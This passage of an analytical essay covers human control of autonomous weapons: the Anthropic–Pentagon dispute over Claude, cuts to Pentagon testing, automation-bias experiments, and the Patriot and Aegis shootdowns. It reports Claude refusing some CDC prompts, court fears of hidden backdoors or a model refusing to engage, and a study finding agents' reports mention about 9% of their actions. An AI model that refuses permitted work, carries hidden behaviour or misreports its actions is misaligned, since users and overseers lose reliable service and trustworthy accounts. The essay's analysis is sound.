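The department had a serious argument about authority. Michael declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested officials would have to phone the company in real time to get an exception to its limits, which no military would want to do during a battle. In the Fortune interview, Amodei accepted that private companies can't go on deciding these matters for long and that Congress should decide them. Michael's memorandum also warned that the department would have to operate a "black box" controlled by a hostile party, with possible hidden biases or backdoors. By the time of the August order, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

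Two courts have since disagreed about the department's response. On 27 August 2026 the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation made under a different statute, so the department can keep excluding Claude. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" because the company could train its restrictions into the model. The dissenting judge thought Congress had written the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to target an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

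On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse thought it would probably agree to a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

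Both sides relied on the claim that the model is unpredictable. Anthropic feared that it would attack the wrong thing, while the appeals judges feared that it would refuse to attack. At a hearing in May, one judge objected that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A tester would have to measure the two failures separately, and neither side has published figures for either.

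The dispute may also affect what other companies say. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials warned in a court filing that the designation could discourage developers from setting safeguards on the use of their products. These officials want the ruling overturned, and there is no public evidence yet that the designation has led a company to keep quiet about a fault. Still, a sales director who reads Hegseth's remark about the other vendors could conclude that raising concerns would put sales at risk.

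### Losses that nobody intends

An Anthropic executive's remark about the use of Claude in a military operation became part of the same dispute after passing through one intermediary, a software company that supplies the department. Michael later cited the remark as Anthropic questioning the operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, thought the task was wrong or illegal, or meant something else. Of these possibilities, a doubt about Claude's ability would have been by far the most urgent for anyone relying on the model.

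One company may supply an autonomous weapon's camera, another its recogniser and a third the aircraft, while the main contractor writes the manual. The recogniser's designers may know that it needs a certain level of contrast, and the camera's designers may know that glare from snow reduces contrast, without anyone at either company knowing that the weapon may work poorly in snow.

Software updates can make good documentation misleading. Suppose the designers retrain the recogniser so that it no longer mistakes tractors for tanks, but the new version mistakes hay bales under tarpaulins for tanks instead. The overall error rate is still 2%, so every figure in the manual remains correct, but an operator who has spent six months learning to watch for tractors is now watching for the wrong error. Large language models are an extreme case. According to the California court's order, Anthropic can't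 update a Claude model as a company updates ordinary software, and has to train a new model to replace it. The department and its cloud providers therefore test each new model before approving it. This testing protects users only if somebody also tells them what has changed.

Units also modify their weapons. In a hypothetical case, a workshop near the front runs out of the original camera and fits a cheaper one. The change would take an afternoon and might not produce any paperwork, so the designers might never find out that the test results no longer quite describe the weapon in use.

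Faster development makes all these losses of information more likely, because testing and documentation take time. In a speech quoted by Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), Hegseth defended this trade-off, saying that the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The argument has some force, since soldiers who wait two years for a better-tested weapon must fight without it in the meantime. But if the faster programme skips the trials in snow, the risk moves from the purchasing office to the operator and to civilians such as the farmer on the tractor.

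DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, might catch such omissions, but it has shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office, arguing that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office had 94 staff before the cuts and would be limited to 46. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The figures probably differ because GAO counted posts and Military Times counted the people in them. Posts had risen to 45 by September 2025. Over one fiscal year, the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, partly because some had finished testing, merged with others or ended.

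GAO (2026) also describes how the office loses knowledge when staff leave. The remaining officials told auditors that they now handle more programmes, often outside their own background, and that the office lacks expertise in electronic warfare. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast acquisition route known as the middle tier. Officials worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid certain tests. The auditors concluded that the cuts raise the chance of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". They did not identify a specific case, and their figures cover all weapons, not only autonomous ones.

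The two changes at DOT&E affect the knowledge gap differently. Restricting the reports withholds established facts from anyone without the right card. Cutting the staff means that testers may never establish the facts, in which case neither designers nor operators would have them to share.

### What designers do not hear

Users also need to pass information back to designers. If the army now expects to fight in the north, the designers need to know before they choose their training footage. An army has good reason not to tell them, because a list of the terrain and seasons in which it wants the weapon to work comes close to a war plan. The company may therefore spend another year improving the recogniser's performance on dry ground.

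Anthropic's case shows how little a supplier may see of its model's use. The California court found that the company can't read the department's prompts to Claude or directly see how the department uses it. The government version of the model records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't access the scores. It doesn't run or supervise the department's evaluations, and only responds to feedback and requests. The company said that feedback from government customers had always been positive, apart from the dispute over restrictions. Claude may have worked well, or customers may have seldom reported failures, and Anthropic has no independent way to find out which.

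A smaller episode in the same order had a better outcome. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic heard, it worked with the agency and its partners to adapt the service. Refusals are easy to report, though, because the user sees them at once and has no reason to feel embarrassed.

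Mistaken strikes are harder to report than successful ones. A loitering weapon destroys its camera on impact, and if the enemy has jammed its radio link, there may be no footage of what it hit. The crew may see smoke and record a success. A unit that discovers it has killed a farmer has an incentive to keep the matter within the chain of command, and the army may classify the report. Suppose that 60 of 100 dives hit tanks, and units report 50 of those hits but only 10 of the 40 mistakes. The designers then see a success rate of 83% instead of 60%. If they use these reports to retrain the recogniser, they may teach it to repeat mistakes that crews recorded as hits.

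American testing policy does little to help with this. GAO compared the Pentagon's rules with leading practices in product development, such as involving testers early and repeatedly collecting user feedback. The rules for software and urgent purchases reflect some of these practices, but the rules for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapon acquisition, largely omit them. These findings concern written policies, so individual programmes may do better.

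### What disclosure could cost

Governments have a reason to keep weaknesses secret besides hiding their mistakes, because an enemy could exploit them. On the stretch of road from the previous section, with 20 tanks and 80 other objects, about 70% of the recogniser's detections are correct if snow raises the rate of wrong flags to 10%. An enemy who has read the company's annex could lower that figure to about 51% by parking another 100 tractors along the road. Tractors are much cheaper than loitering weapons, so disclosure could lead the army to waste money. It could also lead to the deaths of civilians who need to use the road.

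The defence official's argument about AI is a plausible reason to restrict future reports. A single report may reveal little, but a program that reads hundreds of them could find that several weapons share a sensor with the same weakness. The argument is weaker for withdrawing old reports, since any serious adversary could have copied them years ago. POGO, an American watchdog group, has put its own archive of the documents online.

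Most of the harm from disclosing a weapon's failures comes from the enemy learning about them. If the ministry tells cleared users that a weapon failed in snow, a commander can choose another weapon without the enemy finding out. Trade secrets can be protected in a similar way if the users and reviewers who see the logs agree not to share them with the company's competitors. Keeping information from enemies or competitors is therefore not normally a good reason to withhold a known failure from the person who has to decide on the attack.

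Even restricted disclosure is risky, because any additional reader might leak the information, and enemies capture manuals along with the soldiers who carry them. A ministry can limit the damage by giving operators a warning without the evidence behind it. An enemy who read "Do not use over snow" would learn when to move his tanks, but not that the recogniser depends on contrast, which he could exploit in any season. However, the commander couldn't work that out either. She would know to keep the weapon out of a snowy valley, but might launch it over a pale, dry salt flat.

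Access for cleared users does not replace publication. Foreign forces that have bought an American weapon may not hold the right access card, and outside engineers can't point out flaws in a test they haven't seen. Even an American officer with a card has to know that a report exists, find it and recognise that a paragraph about contrast applies to the valley where she is operating.

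## How operators come to understand or misunderstand a weapon

Suppose the manual for the invented weapon now includes a warning that the recogniser labels about one in ten farm vehicles on snow as tanks, and the operator has read it. The weapon is circling over the valley when a box labelled "tank" appears on his screen around a dark shape. He has about eight seconds to stop the dive. To use the warning, he has to remember it, see that it applies to this shape, and believe it over a label that has nearly always been right before.

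### The operator's picture of the machine

When people don't fully understand a machine, they form a mental model, a working idea of how it behaves, to predict what it will do next. Even a crude model can be useful: an operator who thinks a weapon's software looks for dark shapes on pale ground is missing almost everything about how it works, but he would suspect that it might mistake a tractor in the snow for a tank. If he thinks only that it recognises tanks, he may miss this risk because he imagines that it looks for a turret and a gun, as he would.

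The operator also needs to know what the weapon is doing now. Suppose it has one mode in which it waits for his approval and another in which it attacks unless he stops it. If he believes it is waiting when it isn't, he will take his time, and the weapon will attack while he is still looking. This mistake is called mode confusion, and it is most likely when a machine changes mode by itself, for example when jamming weakens the radio link, and shows the change only with a small icon.

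An operator's trust is calibrated when he relies on a machine about as much as its performance justifies. *Meaningful Human Command* notes that over-trust leads operators to miss errors and malfunctions. Under-trust leaves useful functions unused and adds to the operator's workload. In the UNIDIR study *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) expects AI to worsen both problems.

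Trust that fits one place can be badly wrong in another. If the operator trained on the company's test range, nearly every detection he saw was correct, whereas in the valley only about half would be, even without the snow. He would trust the detections too much there, even though he had learned accurately from what he saw on the range.

Watching a machine also makes it harder to step in. *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, a US Army report (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), describes how operators who move from acting to supervising fall "out of the loop" and lose situation awareness, which is the ability to perceive what is there, understand what it means and project what will happen next. The report cites a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which an intermediate level of automation improved people's perception of a situation but not their understanding of it. Supervising can also be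 dull. Three of the 76 people recruited for one of the Army's experiments fell asleep during their session.

Operators' skills can also fade. An operator who has spent two years watching software pick out vehicles has had little practice at picking them out himself, and he needs that skill most when the software is wrong. Regular sessions without the software would help, but they take up training time, which the force may have bought the software to save.

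### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it sufficiently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The paper contrasts this bias with algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. If a weapon attacks unless someone stops it, an operator can show automation bias by not intervening.

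Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, blames operators' mistakes on fast, automatic reasoning, which takes over when people are under pressure. It favours whatever suggestion is in front of them and ignores missing evidence. For example, a man firing a rifle looks like a fighter to an operator who hasn't looked around and seen the wolf that is after his goats. Sharkey therefore rejects level 3 control, in which a human approves a target that the program has selected, although Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it for robot sentries. He relies on an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, people who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate, though Sharkey doesn't say by how much.

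*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the subject, a survey that asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After each answer, most received a recommendation labeled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their minds. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. After AI advice, 20% of people with the least background in AI switched their answers, compared with 25% of those with a moderate background and 16% of those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

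That may be so, but switching is not necessarily a mistake, because taking advice is quite sensible for someone who can barely do the task. Respondents got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, and guessing would have produced 2.5.

Horowitz and Kahn defended using the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. The later study with Samotin suggests that there was. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey:

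| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all counted trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all counted trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser had "extensive testing and training" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
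| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public. The figures of about 45% for rejecting correct advice are harder to believe. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of the rounds, would produce about 524 trials with advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Kahn and colleagues report 516, so their count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed. A cadet who was right the first time and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. If so, the finding that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice is at least partly an artefact of how the trials were counted.

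The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two advisers. This is encouraging because it suggests that trained people use information about testing when they are given it. However, the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding only to the description, and they might respond the same way to claims in a manufacturer's brochure.

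Military education may not explain the difference. The public took the survey in 2022, before many people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took it in 2025, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove the cause. Their design also couldn't detect errors of omission, which matter most for a weapon that attacks unless someone stops it.

Some apparent automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then asked them how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, about half of each group changed their answers (20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human). When the same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The question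 had no right answer and the study had no group without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers just because they were asked again.

A robot's advice can also sway people when it is worthless. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. Participants reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed with them at random.

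### What the screen can show

The most common remedy is to make the machine more transparent to the operator. Wright and colleagues use a model with three levels of information: the machine's goal, the reasons for its actions, and the predicted outcome, including how uncertain that prediction is. For the weapon over the valley, this could mean showing its current state, the reasons for its actions, its confidence and its next action.

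The weapon's present state includes its position, mode and radio link quality. A large, plain mode indicator is probably the easiest way to protect against mode confusion. But if the link drops and the screen keeps showing the last known position, the operator may stop the weapon too late or see no need to stop it.

If a weapon lists its reasons for identifying a target, the operator can check them against the picture. If the screen gives "tracks, turret, hot engine" and he can see wheels, he has grounds to stop the dive. But the list could mislead him if those reasons had little effect on the result, or if it left out most of what happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) studied software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and compared their reports with records of what they had done. The reports mentioned only about 9% of the actions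 and leaned towards outcomes. These agents weren't weapons, but a weapon that summarised its own mission in fluent sentences could leave its operator similarly uninformed.

A confidence figure should direct an operator's attention to doubtful cases. But a recogniser trained without images of tractors on snow can still give one a score of 94%, because the score reflects the images used in training. Even a meaningful figure can mislead people. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes an experiment with pilots who had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who saw only its overall reliability, but many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including correct advice.

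The expected next action may be the most useful item when the operator can still stop the weapon. If he reads "Dives on this point in eight seconds", he knows how long he has and where to look. But this is a forecast, and if a tractor pulls out in front of the targeted tank, the weapon may hit something other than what he approved.

The operator has to take in all this information in the same eight seconds. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a hypothetical fighter pilot supervising drones that send him lists of targets, including a civilian aircraft tagged by mistake. In the rush, he might overlook the error. Puscas similarly argues that dashboards explaining how an AI system works add complexity of their own and can compromise human control.

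### Whether explanations improve decisions

Several experiments have tested this by having people supervise unmanned vehicles with the help of a fallible software adviser.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants direct several vehicles while an intelligent agent proposed two plans for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of agent transparency, and the agent was wrong in three of every eight. Performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload and response times did not.

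Tatasciore and colleagues gave 131 students 200 missions each, with an adviser that was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the screen also showed how the adviser had made its calculations and the predicted effects of conditions such as weather or terrain. With this information, students distinguished good advice from bad more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. About half the students also saw whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, but this made no overall difference. When the adviser was only "somewhat" confident, these students rejected more wrong advice, but also more correct advice.

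The US Army's results were less favourable. Wright and colleagues had 60 people supervise a simulated convoy of three vehicles and watch for threats while software suggested route changes, which were right 66% of the time. One group saw only the suggestion, a second also saw the reason for it, and a third saw the reason and when the underlying report had arrived. Giving the reason reduced uncritical acceptance, but adding the time increased it again, even though a careful officer would want to know how old a report is. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity created by the time. Participants who couldn't tell what an old report implied for the route seem to have relied on the suggestion instead.

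When the team repeated the experiment with more information about the alternative route, the reasons had little effect on complacency, which depended more on differences between individuals.

Other studies conflict too. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, transparency usually improves people's use of advice, though some experiments found no benefit and at least one found more uncritical agreement. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in two of their earlier experiments, transparency helped people accept correct advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice.

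For a weapon, that difference could matter more than overall accuracy. Suppose an adviser is right in 75 cases out of 100. Without explanations, operators accept 80% of its correct advice and 20% of its wrong advice, and so make 80 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 95% of the correct advice and 25% of the wrong advice, and make about 90 correct decisions. An experimenter could report a clear improvement, but wrong attacks would have risen from 5 to a little over 6, and the people wrongly attacked would bear the harm.

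The evidence suggests that explanations do more than make people more confident. Decisions improved in several experiments, and *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers research on autonomous ships, found that explanations improved understanding more consistently than they increased trust. Explanations seem to help when people can check them. The students could see the vehicles' fuel, speed and visibility on the screen and work out which plan was better. The operator over the valley has to check the weapon's output with the weapon's own camera, and he may not be able to tell a tractor from a tank on the screen either.

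### What students can show about trained crews

Experiments with students are good evidence that an effect exists in people but weak evidence of its size in a trained crew, whose members practise for much longer, can check each other's work and may die if they are wrong. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but the participants were undergraduates who hadn't yet commanded anyone. The researchers want to repeat the experiment with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers.

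Experience may not reduce the bias. The software in these experiments gave wrong advice in a quarter to half of cases, because the experimenters needed enough errors to measure. A weapon that has passed its trials may be wrong far less often in familiar conditions. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. A crew that has had a hundred good flights could therefore be more complacent than a student who notices a software error every few minutes. Crews in real shootdowns have both believed wrong outputs and rejected correct ones, as the next section describes.

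Puscas adds that most of the research concerns older, more predictable automation, though she thinks users of autonomous systems may face very similar problems. The most relevant test would be a controlled experiment in which trained crews supervised an autonomous weapon that would attack unless they stopped it, but no such experiment seems to have been published.

### Learning from failures

People readily take good experience as proof of safety. *The Development of Overtrust* gives the example of a mother who considers unboiled tap water safe for baby food because she raised four children on it and they all survived. She may be right, or she may have been lucky. Drivers who take their hands off the wheel without an accident can draw the same conclusion about their cars.

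*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which operators matched their trust to a robot's observed reliability within about 20 interactions, although how well they did so depended on clear feedback. Twenty flights are too few to judge a fairly reliable weapon. If it failed on 2% of flights, an operator would probably see no failures in 20. The feedback is also poor when the weapon destroys its own camera on impact.

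Instructors therefore have to show operators the recogniser's failures. An operator who has watched it label a dozen tractors on snow as tanks knows more than one who has only read about the error. He knows that the "tank" label looks exactly the same when it is wrong, how little time he has, and which details of the picture are worth checking. He has also practised stopping the dive, so he is less likely to need to recall the manual first. If the instructors also show him real tanks on snow, he learns the consequences of an unnecessary abort.

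Training can include too many failures. The same simulation paper cites research in which trust changed sharply when reliability was around 70–80%. A trainee who sees the weapon fail in every other exercise may decide it is useless and ignore it even on dry ground, where it works well. It is better to simulate failures in the conditions that cause them, so that the trainee learns when to doubt the weapon and not just how often.

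Simulators make this affordable, but trainees can learn from them only what the programmers put in. Suppose the programmers apply the overall rate of wrong flags, 2%, in all weather. A trainee meets 200 tractors in simulated snow and sees the recogniser flag four of them as tanks. In the real valley it would flag about 20. He concludes from what feels like experience that snow makes no difference, and another 200 simulated tractors would make him more certain. He may be worse off than a colleague who has never used the simulator and is nervous about snow.

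If the designers know about the snow problem, their colleagues can correct the simulator. If nobody knows about it, training on the simulator will give operators misplaced confidence in the weapon. A force can reduce this risk by having people outside the design team write some of the scenarios and adding failures that units have recorded in the field. Neither measure will cover a failure that nobody has seen yet, but instructors can still teach operators to look for a second source of information whenever a scene differs from those in training.

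Training also goes out of date when the weapon changes. Puscas argues that operators of systems that keep learning in service will need additional training to rebuild their mental models and adjust their trust. After an update like the one that replaced the tractor error with a hay-bale error, the operators with the most experience of the old version could be the slowest to notice the new error. One way to test this is to run exercises that include the new version's known errors, and count separately how many wrong attacks and how many right attacks the operators stop.

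## What went wrong in air defence: the Patriot and Aegis cases

The best-documented failures of crews working with highly automated weapons come from air defence. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

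Both systems are older than the invented tank recogniser and work mainly by rules. Patriot's computer compares an object's flight path and other characteristics with criteria that people have programmed. Investigators could therefore read the criteria and identify those that were too broad, which they might not be able to do with a learned recogniser. The lessons about people apply better to a learned recogniser: how warnings get lost, how crews learn to trust a machine, and what they can do in the time they have. The problem of rare targets also applies, because it depends on what is in the sky and not on the kind of software.

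### An automatic mode from another kind of war

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with two operators. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, which is level 3 on the scale introduced earlier. In automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it, which is level 4.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the manufacturer's engineers telling him that they had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a system from the early 1970s for intercepting missiles at the edge of space in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. When the Army brought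 Patriot into service in 1984, its guidance to units was not to use that mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a crew to handle every step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites a congressional report that put the success rate below 9%. The official figures were higher partly because they counted Patriots that exploded close to a Scud without destroying it. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The apparent success nevertheless left the Army confident in the automatic mode, and users dropped an earlier warning that had been correct. The Army then reduced both the training and the experience of its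 crews.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's public summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry.

A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. The Tornado's descent met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

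The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds, perhaps because he counted from a later moment. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training used generic threats and did not focus on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms.

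The crew also had very little other information. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace picture. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that software chose the target. The battery could send the encrypted IFF challenge, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Its crew had checked the switches and had no reason to think that their own side could not identify them.

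Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Apparently nobody had checked the criteria against Iraq's arsenal before the war.

According to the British account, the crew decided to launch. That would put the engagement at level 3, where human approval is supposed to catch this kind of mistake.

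### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before each launch. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but told units to keep their launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to have them prepared. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

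This was mode confusion, described in the previous section. The new safeguard helped cause it, because keeping the launchers on standby turned an order to make them ready into an order to fire.

Accounts differ on how the F/A-18 became the target. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Hawley wrote the same in 2007, but he later described a track that matched no real object. The interceptor switches on its own seeker as it nears its target, and he believes that the seeker found no missile and locked on to the F/A-18 instead. If he is right, the operators' screens never showed a mislabelled aircraft that they could have recognised.

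Some crews did learn during the war that the screen could be wrong. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, describing missiles that "didn't exist at all in time and space" and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. The operators wondered which targets were real.

Sharkey uses both shootdowns to show what happens when people have little time to veto an attack. This explanation fits the Tornado shootdown better if the Patriot crew had ten seconds than if they had a minute. The problem in the second shootdown was different, because the director didn't realise that his order would start an attack.

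### Where the warnings stopped

A series of operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot's computer sometimes misclassified what it tracked, so testers and developers knew about the weakness. Hawley found that software upgrades did not fully address it and that operator training and written procedures never covered it. According to him, the users either "were not informed" or were informed and took little effective action.

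Hawley's account also explains how so many people could know about a problem without fixing it. Each group could reasonably believe that the problem was someone else's responsibility. The developers kept looking for a technical solution. In the meantime, people assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's errors, but no one tested whether they could. When tests showed crews struggling, officials treated this as a training issue to deal with later, and it mostly went unaddressed.

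The weakness of IFF was more widely known. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted version had performed poorly in many training exercises, and said it remained "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix. Better communication between designers and users would not have helped much, because the armed forces had already seen the failures.

In 1992 Hawley had given system and training developers a broader warning that relying on the automatic mode would lead to trouble. He failed to persuade them, and set out his reasons in an unpublished paper. After the shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened". This is Hawley's own account, and the paper summarised general research on people and automation. An operator who had read it might have been warier of Patriot, but she would not have learned that a descending Tornado could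 look like an anti-radiation missile.

The crews were also working in conditions very different from those that suited the automatic mode. The Defense Science Board considered largely automatic operation appropriate for heavy missile attacks, but Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles in a month, among some 41,000 coalition flights. Two shootdowns is about one per 20,500 flights, which would look like an excellent record in a trial. By the rule of three used earlier, testers would need about 61,500 flights without a mistake to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower than that. These figures are rough because some flights passed several batteries and others none. Yet the two aircraft made up 18% of the 11 targets that US Patriot units engaged.

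According to SpaceNews, Raytheon, which builds Patriot, said the board's report had validated that the system performed as designed. Even if the software did perform as designed, the design itself could still have been at fault. The board judged the missile defence a substantial success, with eight of the nine missiles destroyed and the ninth probably destroyed, but it also found that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were poorly suited to the war.

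### The Vincennes had the right data

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. It appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47, and the decision to fire came at 10:51. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter. It did not answer their radio warnings, probably because its pilot was not monitoring those channels. The crew told the captain that the aircraft was descending, but according to the Pentagon investigation that Bode and Watts draw on, Aegis showed it climbing.

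The misreading may have come from a change in the airliner's label. Aegis first labelled it 4474, then automatically relabelled it 4131 and gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know about the change. Anyone who looked up 4474 after that would have found the Navy aircraft, which was descending.

More disclosure from the designers would have done little to prevent the confusion about altitude, because that information was already available on board. A display that made it obvious whether an aircraft was climbing, and warned when a track number was reassigned, might have prevented the mistake. The Navy did redesign parts of the Aegis display after a seven-year research project. But better screens would not have fully made up for the crew's inexperience. No Aegis cruiser had been in combat before, and several senior people in the control room were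 reportedly unfamiliar with the computerised version of their jobs. The crew may have known, as the designers did, that track numbers could pass from one aircraft to another, but they had never had to remember it during a gunfight.

The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate without Aegis, had the same radar data and held his fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft. He was probably under less pressure, since his ship was not fighting the gunboats.

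The Patriot crews accepted false data, so a general instruction to trust the computer less might have saved the Tornado. The same instruction would have been useless or harmful on the Vincennes, where the crew went against correct data.

### Automation or training?

Bode and Watts argue that automation in air defence has gradually reduced what human control means. Their evidence is a catalogue of 28 systems and cases that include Patriot, the Vincennes and two airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. In their account, militaries automate one task after another, usually to gain speed. The operator's job shifts from controlling the weapon to monitoring it, with less time and a weaker grasp of what the machine is doing. Several short-range systems can reportedly go from detection to firing in about six seconds. When something goes wrong, officials tend to blame human error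 and carry on automating. A minimal human role then comes to seem normal, which could undercut any treaty that requires meaningful control. Hawley gives some support to this last step. American missile defences have long had to remain under "positive human control", but in his experience officials accept little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting that requirement.

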